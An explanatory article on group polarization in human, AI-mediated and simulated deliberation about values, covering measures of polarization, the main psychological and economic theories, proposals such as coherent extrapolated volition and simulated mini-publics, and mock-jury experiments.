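# Group Polarization in AI-Mediated and Simulated Deliberation about Values

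## What group polarization is, and why AI systems are used in discussions of values

Social psychologists call it group polarization when discussion moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. For example, women who hold moderately feminist views tend to hold stronger ones after discussing feminism with each other. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes similar cases from several countries. French citizens became more critical of the United States and its economic aid after discussing them. White people disposed to racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions African Americans faced in American cities, while white people without that disposition became more willing.

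That last pair of results shows why the word "polarization" is confusing. Each group moved further from the middle, and because the two leaned in opposite directions, the distance between them also grew. Newspapers usually mean this distance when they write about polarized voters or parties. A clearer name is the between-group gap, the distance between the average views of two groups. This gap can widen even as each group becomes more united.

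Discussion can also move a group's average view back toward the middle of the scale, which is called moderation. Homogenization means that members' views become more similar, whether or not the average moves. The average can also become more extreme while members' views stay as far apart as before.

Research on group polarization began with how a group's joint decision may differ from what its members privately think. In the early 1960s James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students twelve problems about risk. One asked how likely a new company's survival must be before someone should leave a secure job to join it. Each student answered alone, then the group had to agree on one answer, then each student answered alone again. Sunstein reports that in twelve of the thirteen groups, the agreed answers tended to be riskier than the members' first private ones. This is called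 a choice shift, a difference between a joint decision and the average or median of earlier private views. The private answers moved less. After discussion, 39 percent were riskier, 45 percent were unchanged and 16 percent were more cautious. Later experimenters found that groups became more cautious on some problems, such as whether to marry, so the effect was not a general shift toward risk.

### Two measures and an invented example

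Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, give simple formulas for two of these movements, which they applied to twenty-one Deliberative Polls, organized citizen discussions in small groups. They score each person's view from 0 to 1, with .5 as neutral. Polarization is

P = (mean after − mean before) × S

where S is +1 if the group started above .5 and −1 if it started below. P is therefore positive when the mean moves toward the nearer end of the scale and negative when the group moderates. Homogenization is

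H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

which is positive when the members have drawn together.

In an invented example, five people discuss whether an AI assistant should refuse to write jokes about religion. A position of 0 means "never refuse" and 1 means "always refuse".

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' views | .55, .60, .65, .70, .75 | .75, .75, .80, .80, .80 | |
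| Mean | .65 | .78 | P = .13 |
| Standard deviation | .071 | .024 | H = .046 |

(The standard deviation divides by the number of members, and H is calculated from the unrounded figures.) The five members began mildly in favor of refusing and ended firmly in favor. They also ended within .05 of each other, so a statement that suits one of them will suit them all. If developers scored an AI system only on how much agreement it produced, they would count this discussion as a success, and the score would not reflect the shift in the mean.

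If the five then signed a joint statement equivalent to .80, the choice shift from their starting mean would be .15. A second invented group, the mirror image of the first, starts at a mean of .35 and ends at .22. Both groups have homogenized, and the gap between their means has grown from .30 to .56.

P is undefined for a group whose mean starts at exactly .5, because neither end of the scale is nearer, so the measure cannot show that group polarizing however far its mean moves. P can also count a shift as moderation when the group ends up further from neutral than it began. In an example from Luskin and colleagues, the mean goes from .6 to .1. P is −.5, which counts as moderation, but the group ends .4 from neutral after starting only .1 away. Anyone who reports moderation should therefore report the final mean too.

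### Where the middle is, and whether it matters

The sign of P depends on which opinion falls at .5, the scale's midpoint, and on a question of values someone has to choose that. Suppose a questionnaire asks how freely an AI assistant should discuss assisted dying, from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("with anyone who asks"). If a group moves from .60 to .70, it has moved away from the midpoint, which counts as polarization. Now suppose a second researcher thinks the most restrictive answers are too unreasonable to include, and starts the scale at what was .40. The same people with the same opinions now move from .33 to .50, which counts as moderation.

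*Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) defines polarization relative to an issue's neutral reference point, and argues that people in discussion may replace the policy question with an easier one that has a different neutral point. This would strengthen polarization on one side of the policy and suppress it on the other. Sunstein avoids part of this difficulty by defining "extreme" relative to the group's initial disposition, but a researcher still needs a neutral point to decide which way the group leaned at the start.

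The blog post *Centrist Bias in Polarization Research* objects to treating the midpoint of a survey scale as the sound or decent position, and points out that doing so would have counted against past racial justice movements.

Luskin and colleagues make the same worry more precise by supposing that each person has a "full-consideration" attitude, the one he or she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. A change is a distortion if it leads away from that attitude. Like-minded neighbors and selective media can make people's views more extreme than their full-consideration attitudes, while ignorance and inattention can keep them more moderate. A good discussion may therefore rightly move people who had hardly thought about an issue toward one end. If full consideration would put a group at .80 and inattention has left it at .60, a discussion that moves it to .72 brings it closer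 to its considered view. If the considered view were .55, the same shift (P = .12) would be a distortion. Nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, so P alone cannot show whether a discussion has improved or distorted a group's views.

A shrinking spread of views can also be mistaken for polarization. Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, re-examined a 1969 experiment in which people discussed Charles de Gaulle's presidency. Turner showed that the recorded average could have risen without any change in the underlying average if the members' views had converged. A response scale with a maximum is enough to produce this effect. Suppose five people have true views of .4, .6, .8, 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale that stops at 1. The fifth person has to choose 1, so the recorded mean is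 .76, although the true mean is .80. If all five then converge on .8, the recorded mean rises to .80, and a researcher will find a P of .04 even though the group only became more homogeneous. Turner's calculations are worst cases, so they show that this explanation may fit the published data, but not that it is correct.

### How AI enters the discussion

Deliberation uses language at nearly every stage, and *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) considers it natural to ask whether large language models, which produce and analyze language, could help. People have proposed or built several kinds of LLM tools for this purpose.

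An AI mediator reads the views of human participants and writes statements meant to win their common support. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built an early one at DeepMind in 2022, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, and Google DeepMind's later Habermas Machine has the same purpose. An AI facilitator posts messages while people talk, such as a summary, a question or an argument that nobody has raised. An AI delegate is a language model that takes part on behalf of one real person. In a simulated deliberation, every participant is a language model, often instructed to play a particular person. The description of that person given to the model is called its persona.

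P and H mean different things in each of these settings. With a mediator or facilitator, people read, argue and change their minds themselves, and researchers can ask for their views before and after. Delegates may shift position without the people they represent hearing the arguments. In a simulated deliberation, no human's views change, so P measures a change in what the models write, which may differ from how real people's views would have changed.

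The practical reason to use AI systems in discussions of values is scale. Online platforms already let large numbers of people vote on short statements, and use machine learning to group the voters and identify points of consensus. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* credits these platforms with a large gain in participation, but notes that they make little use of what people write and may miss the reasoning behind their votes. Language models can at least process written comments, including the reasons people give for their votes.

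### Why anyone would settle values this way

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot will tell racist jokes and how it will answer questions about abortion. The company's staff can write the rules themselves, or they can specify a procedure for finding out what people would want. The most ambitious version of such a procedure predates language models.

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the first goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a perfectly ordinary sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would choose with better knowledge and more thought. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky's target is "our wish if we knew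 more, thought faster", had become more like the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI acts on those wishes only where they cohere. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60 percent. Where people's extrapolated wishes scatter, the AI should leave the options open, and it should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

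Yudkowsky preferred this procedure to a list of moral principles for several reasons. Programmers have no special claim to choose for everybody, and whatever they left off the list would be lost. Moral opinion also changes. Buses were segregated within living memory, and people a few years from now may be just as appalled by something that seems normal today. A procedure can allow for that growth instead of freezing the morals of whoever wrote the list. People who disagree deeply might also accept a common procedure even if they would fight over a list.

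The phrase about growing up together makes group discussion part of the definition. Yudkowsky thought it wrong to extrapolate each person as if they made every decision alone in a padded cell, because people form their values in company and some of the social forces involved make them kinder. But company also produces group polarization. An extrapolated humanity that talked mainly in like-minded circles might reach quite different values from one whose members mixed more widely. Yudkowsky allowed that the extrapolation might leave out some social dynamics as not worth following. Somebody, or the AI, would then have to know which changes of mind were growth and which were drift, and this raises the full-consideration problem again. Requiring coherence gives little protection, because discussion can create coherence, as it did in the invented example, where the five people disagreed less after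 they had polarized.

Yudkowsky's proposal was tentative. He thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict, though no more so than individual volition, and warned readers that he might scrap the idea within a year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI, to be attempted only by builders who are extremely confident that they can align such a system with a complicated target. Nobody could use it to decide what a chatbot should say about questions such as abortion.

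Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, tried to bring the idea within reach of existing models. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, a blog post of March 2023, separates two problems. One is to fit an AI to the person using it. The other is to decide what the defaults and limits should be for everyone, which technology companies mostly did on their own. For the second problem Leike looked to mini-publics, small bodies of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and decide. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and training a model may call for millions of value judgments. So Leike proposed to imitate mini-publics in four steps:

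1. Collect questions of value that chatbots actually face, such as gray areas in a company's content policy.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to supply facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind his or her views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background text.
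4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine the results, whether by debate until they reach a compromise or by some form of vote.

Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to object. This would start a simulated mini-public to deliberate on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the whole debate or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with the answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training. Leike estimated that the cheap models of early 2023 could simulate tens of hours of deliberation for a dollar. He intended the simulation as a cheap approximation of human decisions, with people still making the important ones.

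Leike's subtitle, "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models", explicitly links the proposal to Yudkowsky. But Leike's proposal does not extrapolate moral progress. The simulated citizens represent what people value now, so developers must record new human deliberations when people change their minds. The system therefore makes moral progress no faster than people do, which Leike considers a drawback.

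Leike lists six drawbacks. None is group polarization, but two come close: much depends on how the results are combined, and models of the time were poor at simulating people who change their minds during a debate. Leike also asks how a simulated participant who knows little about a topic could learn about it without being pushed onto a single track that shapes the final decision. Two of the suggested checks would help expose polarization. Developers could rerun a deliberation with different simulated participants to see how much the outcome changes, and they could compare simulated outcomes with those of real mini-publics. The second check would reveal more, but it is also the most expensive.

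The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* also raises concerns about how participants are chosen. It accepts that Leike's scheme is fair in theory and gives no organization unlimited power. But it asks what a company would do if its jury of ordinary people reached a conclusion the company disliked, and whether it would handpick jurors to get the answer it wanted. Handpicked jurors are likely to be like-minded, and a company using simulated jurors could handpick them just by changing their personas.

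Developers mostly asked real people when they first consulted the public on such questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes public-input processes with Anthropic and OpenAI. The organization's 2023 program included a pilot with OpenAI about which risks of language models the American public wanted measured and reduced.

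## Theories of why discussion moves groups, and what an AI changes

Predicting whether an AI would make a discussion more or less polarizing requires knowing why discussion polarizes people. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* lists the explanations that dominated early research: rules for turning individual choices into a group decision, the exchange of arguments, comparison with other members, and a weaker sense of responsibility in a large group. Economists have since added accounts in which people learn rationally from each other or exaggerate to get their way. Several of these mechanisms may operate in the same discussion, so an AI could weaken one and strengthen another.

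### Persuasive arguments

According to persuasive arguments theory, people favor the side for which they know more and better arguments. Members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the same side, but each knows some that others don't. When they talk, each hears some new arguments, most of which support the side they already favor.

Suppose four people discuss whether a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice. Each knows two arguments for refusing that the others don't know, and all four know the same single argument against. If every argument counts equally, each person starts at a net score of +1. After they share all their arguments, each knows eight for refusing and one against, a net score of +7.

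| What each member knows | For | Against | Net | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2 | 1 | +1 | 67% |
| After each member mentions one argument for | 5 | 1 | +4 | 83% |
| After full pooling | 8 | 1 | +7 | 89% |
| After full pooling, and an AI repeats the pool | 8 | 1 | +7 | 89% |
| After full pooling, and an AI adds six missing arguments against | 8 | 7 | +1 | 53% |

On this theory, an AI that repeats arguments everyone has heard should change nothing. But people rarely say everything they know. If each of the four mentions only one argument for refusing, they reach +4. If a facilitator collected everyone's arguments in writing and posted a complete, accurate summary, they would reach +7, so the facilitator would polarize the group without adding any arguments of its own.

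Collecting arguments in private can also have the opposite effect. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) notes that people in the minority often silence themselves, so the group never hears some of what they know. If one of the four had withheld three more arguments against, a complete summary would include them.

When the AI adds six missing arguments against, the net score returns to +1, and the group ends where it started. If people judge by the share of arguments on each side, though, the group moderates, from 67 percent to 53 percent. The right number of additions therefore depends on how people combine arguments. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (Hinsz and Davis, 1984) found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both had significant effects. A version of the theory in which people take a weighted average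 of the arguments proved incomplete because it could not account for the effect of number. Six weak arguments would presumably have less effect than six good ones. And if there really are eight good arguments on one side of a question for every one on the other, an AI that invents six more to balance them is distorting the discussion.

Repetition may also make groups more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing a view reliably made people more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. This is hard to explain with a theory in which only new arguments change people's views. An AI that keeps restating what the group has said might encourage members to do the same, although the study covered only repetition among people.

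### Social comparison and the typical member

According to social comparison theory, a group can polarize without hearing any new arguments. People want others to think well of them, which in a like-minded group means being at least as committed as everyone else. *Polarized Ukraine 2014* describes two steps: people estimate the group's average view, and then they express a slightly more extreme one. When several people do this, the average moves and the comparison starts again.

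Suppose the five people from the earlier example, at .55, .60, .65, .70 and .75, each want to be at least .05 above the average. The average is .65, so the three below .70 move up to .70. That raises the average to .71, and all five then move to .76, which is beyond the most extreme starting view. Under this rule they would keep moving until they reached the end of the scale. Real groups stop before that, so people must also have some idea of how far is too far.

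An AI mediator can change what people compare themselves with. If it shows the group's average position after each round, everyone gets an exact figure to exceed. If it withholds positions until people have given their final private answers, they have much less to compare themselves with. Hiding names may not be enough to prevent polarization, since Sia and colleagues found in 2002 that online groups whose members could not see or identify each other could polarize even more than groups that met in person.

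According to self-categorization theory, people who see themselves as members of a group move toward its most typical member, who is close to the rest of the group and far from its opponents. A common measure of typicality divides a member's average distance from the opponents by the member's average distance from the rest of the group. With the same five people and opponents at .50, the member at .65 scores .15/.075 = 2.0 and the member at .70 scores .20/.0875 = 2.3, so the group should move toward .70, although its average is .65. If the opponents are at .90 instead, the most typical member is the one at .60, and the group should moderate by moving toward that position.

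Michael Hogg and colleagues tested this in 1990 with problems about risk. As they had predicted, groups that faced a riskier group moved toward caution, groups that faced a more cautious one moved toward risk, and groups placed between the two converged on their own starting average. On this account, an AI summary of "what the other side thinks" could polarize a group even if it were entirely fair. A related problem is that a model given a persona with little more than a party label can only imitate the party's typical member.

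Psychologists debated through the 1970s whether arguments or social comparison caused groups to shift. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivated people to shift and arguments helped them do it. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replied that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which combined experiments from both camps, largely settled the dispute by finding good evidence for both processes, which could operate together or separately. Persuasive arguments tended to have larger effects, which is a reason to look first at which arguments an AI adds or leaves out. But the size of an effect depends partly on how strongly the experimenters manipulated each process, so these results don't show how much each contributes to the shift in an ordinary discussion. The article *Meta-analysis*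 still uses the choice between group norms and arguments as its example of an unanswered theoretical question.

*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out that both theories predict polarization for every like-minded group discussing a matter of judgment, however its members' opinions are distributed. A developer therefore cannot use them to predict which groups will move a lot and which hardly at all. There is also little evidence on what happens when an AI mediator controls who hears whom. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) found only one earlier experiment that had varied the communication network. That experiment reported no effect of the network, but its groups had barely polarized.

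### Decision rules

A group can make a more extreme decision than its members would even if nobody changes his or her mind. Suppose each person in a large population has a .6 probability of favoring the severe of two options. If five people chosen at random decide by majority, the probability that at least three favor severity is

10(.6³)(.4²) + 5(.6⁴)(.4) + .6⁵ = .346 + .259 + .078 = .683

The group chooses the severe option 68 percent of the time. With eleven people the figure is 75 percent, and with 101 it is about 98 percent. If the starting probability were .4, groups would shift toward leniency by the same arithmetic.

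Other decision rules give different results. If the severe option needs a unanimous vote, a group of five chooses it only 8 percent of the time (.6⁵). If one member chosen at random decides, the group chooses it 60 percent of the time, as often as an individual member would. On a continuous scale, a group that adopts its median view can shift away from its mean without any persuasion. For example, five members at .40, .75, .80, .80 and .85 have a mean of .72 and a median of .80, a choice shift of .08.

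Any system that turns many views into one answer can exaggerate the majority's lead. An AI mediator that looks for the statement most people will accept is applying something close to majority rule. The effect is strongest in very large groups, which simulation makes easy to use. Suppose a company asked 101 simulated citizens about each gray area in its content policy and trained a chatbot on the majority verdicts. Where opinion was split 60 to 40, the chatbot would learn the majority's answer almost every time. Reporting the split along with each verdict would at least preserve the information about how divided opinion was.

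Private answers collected after the group has decided show whether the decision rule alone explains the shift. In Stoner's experiment it did not, because the private answers also became riskier on balance, though they moved less than the agreed ones. Hinsz and Davis likewise concluded that researchers should distinguish polarization from choice shifts. The distinction also applies to mock juries, which may become more severe than their individual members.

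### Pooling independent evidence

Polarization can also be the right response to what other people know. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and five people each have an independent piece of evidence that points to the correct one 60 percent of the time. Each person alone should be 60 percent confident in the answer their evidence favors. If all five pieces point the same way, the odds are (.6/.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which justifies 88 percent confidence. After sharing their evidence, all five people should therefore be more confident than any of them was before.

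Roux and Sobel generalized this idea in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (2015). In their model, groups and individuals want the same thing and reason correctly, but groups have better information. Under certain conditions, a group's best decisions vary more from case to case than an individual's, because people with little evidence stay near their starting view while those with more evidence have reason to move away from it.

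The calculation assumes that the five people have independent evidence. If they all read the same article, they share one piece of evidence, and their agreement justifies only 60 percent confidence. Even a small chance of copying greatly lowers the confidence that agreement justifies. If there is a 10 percent chance that all five are repeating one source and a 90 percent chance that their evidence is independent, unanimous agreement justifies 73 percent confidence, because people repeating one source always agree, while people with independent evidence seldom all do. If the chance of copying is one half, the figure falls to 62 percent.

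Five instances of one language model are much more like five readers of the same article than five witnesses. They learned from the same data, and the same training shaped their habits of judgment. Different personas and randomness in word choice may vary their answers, but neither adds evidence about the question. Unless each instance has read different documents or interviewed different people, a unanimous simulated panel should make an observer hardly more confident than a single answer from the model would. Using models from several companies helps only as far as their errors differ. AI delegates are a mixed case, since each may have information from the person it represents that the others lack, but interpret it the same way they would.

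Questions of value may have no correct answer for evidence to support, but the argument still applies to the factual questions relevant to people's values, such as whether refusing to give medical advice leaves users worse off.

People can also fail to pool what they know. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) models people who hold different beliefs before they see any evidence and cannot observe each other's starting beliefs. They eventually share all their private information if those beliefs are correlated, but if the beliefs are independent, some information never comes out, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely. This happens because listeners cannot tell whether a confident opinion comes from strong evidence or a strong prior belief. A mediator could help them tell the difference by asking each participant separately what they believed before and what evidence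 changed their mind.

### Averaging, and where it stops

People may also do something simpler than weighing evidence and just move toward each other. In the standard model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(next) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Let M be the most extreme opinion in the group. Replacing every opinion on the right with M cannot lower the total, and it makes the total exactly M, so nobody's next opinion can exceed M. The same argument applies to every later round, so averaging never moves anyone beyond the most extreme starting opinion. Five people who are each 60 percent confident stay at 60 percent if they average, whereas combining their evidence would justify 88 percent if each had separate evidence.

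One stubborn member can polarize a group even if everyone else moves toward the average. Suppose three members start at .60 and a fourth at .90, for a mean of .675. The fourth never moves, and the others repeatedly adopt the group's average. After one round the mean is .73, and over time everyone approaches .90. In *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, Turner and Smaldino propose stubborn extremists as a simpler explanation than the older theories, which they think rely on questionable assumptions about human psychology. On this account, an AI participant that never changes its position could be enough to move a group toward an extreme or toward the middle, depending on the position its developer gave it.

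But stubbornness cannot fully explain why discussion moves groups. According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, groups sometimes end up with views more extreme than any member's initial rating. Averaging alone cannot produce that result, even if some members are stubborn, but new arguments, social comparison and pooled evidence can.

Noise in the messages also affects whether people reach consensus. In Banerjee and Compte's model, from *Consensus and Disagreement*, people choose how much weight to keep on their own initial opinions. They keep none, and reach consensus by pure averaging, only if messages arrive without noise. With even a little noise, they keep some weight on those opinions, and disagreement grows. An AI that summarizes people's views inaccurately might therefore make them hold on to their initial opinions, while an accurate one would help them converge. Neither changes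 the limit on how far people can move, since averaging in one's own initial opinion cannot take anyone outside the group's original range.

### Strategic exaggeration

The theories so far assume that people state their views sincerely. The American Marketing Association's *Taking the Temperature of the Room* (2023) describes a theory by Ganesh Iyer and Hema Yoganarasimhan in which people exaggerate their positions to pull the group's decision closer to their own beliefs. Suppose four people want a room at 20°C, a fifth wants 24°C, and the thermostat is set to the average of their answers. Honest answers give 20.8°C, but the fifth person can get exactly 24°C by asking for 40°C. If the thermostat is set to the median instead, it stays at 20°C whatever the fifth person says.

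In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) suggest that something similar could happen before any decision, when a platform shows participants a summary of everyone's views. In their example, 27 people name their preferred temperatures: nine from 11 to 19°C, nine from 21 to 29°C and nine from 31 to 39°C. The platform displays three representative temperatures, chosen to minimize the total squared distance from each answer to its nearest representative, which is also the goal of k-means, a widely used clustering method. If everyone answers honestly, the platform displays 15, 25 and 35°C.

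Now suppose the person who wants 32°C says 55°C instead. That answer is so far from the rest that it gets its own representative, which leaves two for the other 26 people. The platform then displays 17.9, 32.8 and 55°C, and anyone who takes the middle figure for the middle ground will place it within a degree of the 32°C the exaggerator wants. Saying 54°C would have backfired, because that answer would have shared a representative with the warm group. The display would have been 15, 25.6 and 38.3°C, with the nearest figure further from 32°C than if the person had answered honestly.

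The arithmetic is correct, but the trick works only under fairly demanding conditions. The exaggerator has to know a lot about everyone else's answers, as the gap between 54 and 55 shows. At 55°C the winning arrangement has a total squared distance of 496.0 and the next best has 496.3, so a small change in someone else's answer could reverse the result. Others must also treat the middle figure as the middle ground and move toward it. Behrens and colleagues suggest showing how many people each representative stands for, which here would be 14, 12 and 1. Anyone who looked at these counts would see the trick, though Behrens and colleagues leave open how much people would respond to them.

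Their example also has only one exaggerator. If the person who wants 18°C exaggerates in the other direction and says −5°C, the same method gives 11.6, 25 and 38.4°C. The middle figure returns to its original value, and both exaggerators are worse off than if everyone had been honest. The exaggerator who wants a warmer temperature could then regain the advantage by saying 59°C, which gives 14.1, 31 and 59°C. So exaggeration can escalate in this example, as Behrens and colleagues fear, at least if people can work out their best reply. They conjecture that proposals will diverge and become ever more extreme, but say this still needs a formal model.

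How much a liar gains depends on the formula. Medians and quantiles give people no reason to misreport their views on a single scale, but they can when views have several dimensions. Minimizing plain distances instead of squared ones gives 15, 25 and 36°C after the same lie, so the liar does not clearly gain. The hypothesis is weaker still for language models, because nobody knows what notion of distance, if any, a model uses when it summarizes thousands of comments. Behrens and colleagues say only that such summaries might have similar effects. The risk seems greatest when developers instruct a model to cover the full range of opinion, since one unusual comment may then get as much space as a hundred similar ones. Participants could exploit this without understanding the model, by trying several drafts and seeing which kind it features.

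### Predictions that separate the theories

These explanations often predict the same shift in an ordinary discussion. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one part of the discussion at a time, which AI systems make easy.

| Change to the discussion | Should still move private views | Should have little effect on them |
|---|---|---|
| Members see positions but no arguments | Social comparison; pooling, if the positions rest on separate evidence | Persuasive arguments |
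| Members read new arguments but see no positions | Persuasive arguments; pooling, if the arguments carry evidence | Social comparison |
| Members vote, without discussion | | Decision rules, which change only the joint result |
| Members learn that all the messages came from one source | Persuasive arguments, if the arguments are new | Pooling, beyond what one source justifies |

If people exaggerate strategically, their public statements should differ from their private answers, at least until others start to believe the exaggerations.

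The two theories also make opposite predictions about groups split evenly between opposing views. Social comparison within each half should widen the gap between them, whereas persuasive arguments theory predicts that the gap will narrow because each half hears arguments it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in such groups. The gap narrowed greatly, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The gap narrowed less on popular topics, as persuasive arguments theory would predict if people already know most of the arguments about them. This suggests that an AI facilitator would shift opinions more by introducing the other side's arguments than by restating the group's own, provided that the arguments are new to the people reading them.

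In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested proposed mechanisms of polarization on language models. They gave four simulated participants starting views of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. To test each mechanism separately, they added a sentence representing it to every persona. Across 24 setups with three models, the groups without an added sentence hardly moved (an average of −.09). Telling participants that unfamiliar arguments won them over more easily, to represent persuasive arguments, changed the shift by .19, which was too uncertain to count as an effect. Only conformity pressure had an established effect, and it moved the groups .23 points toward moderation. Telling participants to say what they really think produced two and a half times as much discussion but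 no established increase in polarization.

This is weak evidence against persuasive arguments theory. The added sentence made the participants more willing to accept new arguments but did not supply any. All four participants in a group ran on the same model, so they probably knew much the same arguments, and in that case the theory predicts little movement. A better test would give each participant two arguments that the others lack, as in the example of the four people and the chatbot. The theory predicts that the group would polarize under this condition, but not if all four received the same two arguments.

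## Experiments on mock juries and like-minded groups

Psychologists learned most of what they know about group polarization by having small groups of people talk. *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961) reported the shift toward risk that began this research, and others found the same shift among people of various ages and occupations in a dozen countries. In one problem used in later research, Helen, who earns a comfortable living from cheap westerns, wonders whether to write a serious novel that might fail. In another, Roger, who has two children, a modest salary and no savings, wonders whether to sell his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. After discussion, people advised Helen to take more risk than they had at first, and Roger to take less. Most people would encourage Helen more than Roger before talking to anyone, so discussion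 strengthened an existing difference.

### From risk to attitudes

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that attitudes move in the same way. In separate experiments, groups of French students discussed President de Gaulle, whom they mildly approved of, and Americans, whom they mildly disapproved of. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average moved from .90 to 1.18 on de Gaulle and from −.61 to −1.09 on Americans. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed these experiments and nine other early studies in *Group-Induced Extremization*.

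Each group had to agree on a position, so part of this movement could be a choice shift. But when Moscovici and Zavalloni asked for private answers again afterward, the shift had lasted. Answering the same questions twice does not explain the movement either, because in three of the early studies, people who answered twice without discussion did not change their views.

The averages that Lamm and colleagues list can be converted to P, the 0-to-1 measure of polarization. Besides the French experiments, the table includes a 1970 study by David Myers and George Bishop, who sorted high school students into more and less racially prejudiced groups and had them discuss issues such as open housing. It also includes a 1972 study in which Gouge and Fraser asked groups to agree on statements about social issues.

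| Groups and topic | Scale | Before | After | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | .90 | 1.18 | .05 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, Americans | −3 to +3 | −.61 | −1.09 | .08 |
| Myers and Bishop, more prejudiced students | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | .11 |
| Myers and Bishop, less prejudiced students | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | .03 |
| Gouge and Fraser, statements most people agreed with | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | .08 |
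| Gouge and Fraser, statements most people disagreed with | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | .02 |

One discussion typically moved a group by 2 to 11 percent of the scale. Opposite sides often moved by very different amounts, so a wider gap between them doesn't mean that both moved equally. In Myers and Bishop's experiment, the gap between groups of more and less prejudiced students grew from 4.04 to 6.42 points, and the more prejudiced students accounted for four-fifths of the increase.

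A group's average can also become more extreme even if no member does. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. The person at −2 moves to 0, and nobody else changes. The group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which is a P of .05. Yet the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0, because the only person who moved became more moderate.

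Lamm and colleagues think this explains much of the early evidence. In most of the groups, a minority probably heard more arguments against its view than for it and felt pressure to conform to the majority. The researchers accept that this cannot be the whole explanation, because individual members also became more extreme in one experiment.

If an AI mediator reaches agreement by moving objectors to the majority's view, the group will polarize even if the majority's own views become no more extreme. Whether that is a problem depends on why the objectors gave way. A developer can at least see who moved by recording each person's change as well as the group's average.

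### Juries that set punishments

Juries, like mediators, have to turn several judgments into one answer. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment on top of compensation. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed about 500 mock juries of six. Each person recorded a private judgment about a case, then deliberated with their jury to reach a joint verdict, either a rating of how severely to punish the defendant or a sum in dollars.

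The juries' ratings followed the usual pattern, tending to be more severe than jurors' private ratings when those favored severe punishment and more lenient when they favored mild punishment. Most dollar awards were higher than the median juror's figure, which Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman call a severity shift. Of the juries that awarded damages, 27 percent awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had named beforehand.

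Part of the difference may be arithmetic. Suppose six jurors privately favor $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $10 million. The median is $400,000, but the mean is about $2 million. A jury that averages these figures will award about five times the median, even if no one was persuaded that a high award is right. On a rating scale that stops at 8, one severe juror can raise the mean much less. If the ratings are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 8, the median is 4.5 and the mean is only 4.8.

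Averaging cannot produce an award above the highest figure any juror started with, though, and it can match that figure only if all six jurors started with it. To explain the 27 percent of juries that matched or exceeded their highest member's figure, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman propose a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which the person who wants a higher award has the easier case to make. Once everyone agrees that a company behaved badly, a juror can argue that it will hardly notice a small sum, while a juror who wants a lower award may seem to be excusing the company. This advantage would push awards up whether the group began with high figures or low ones.

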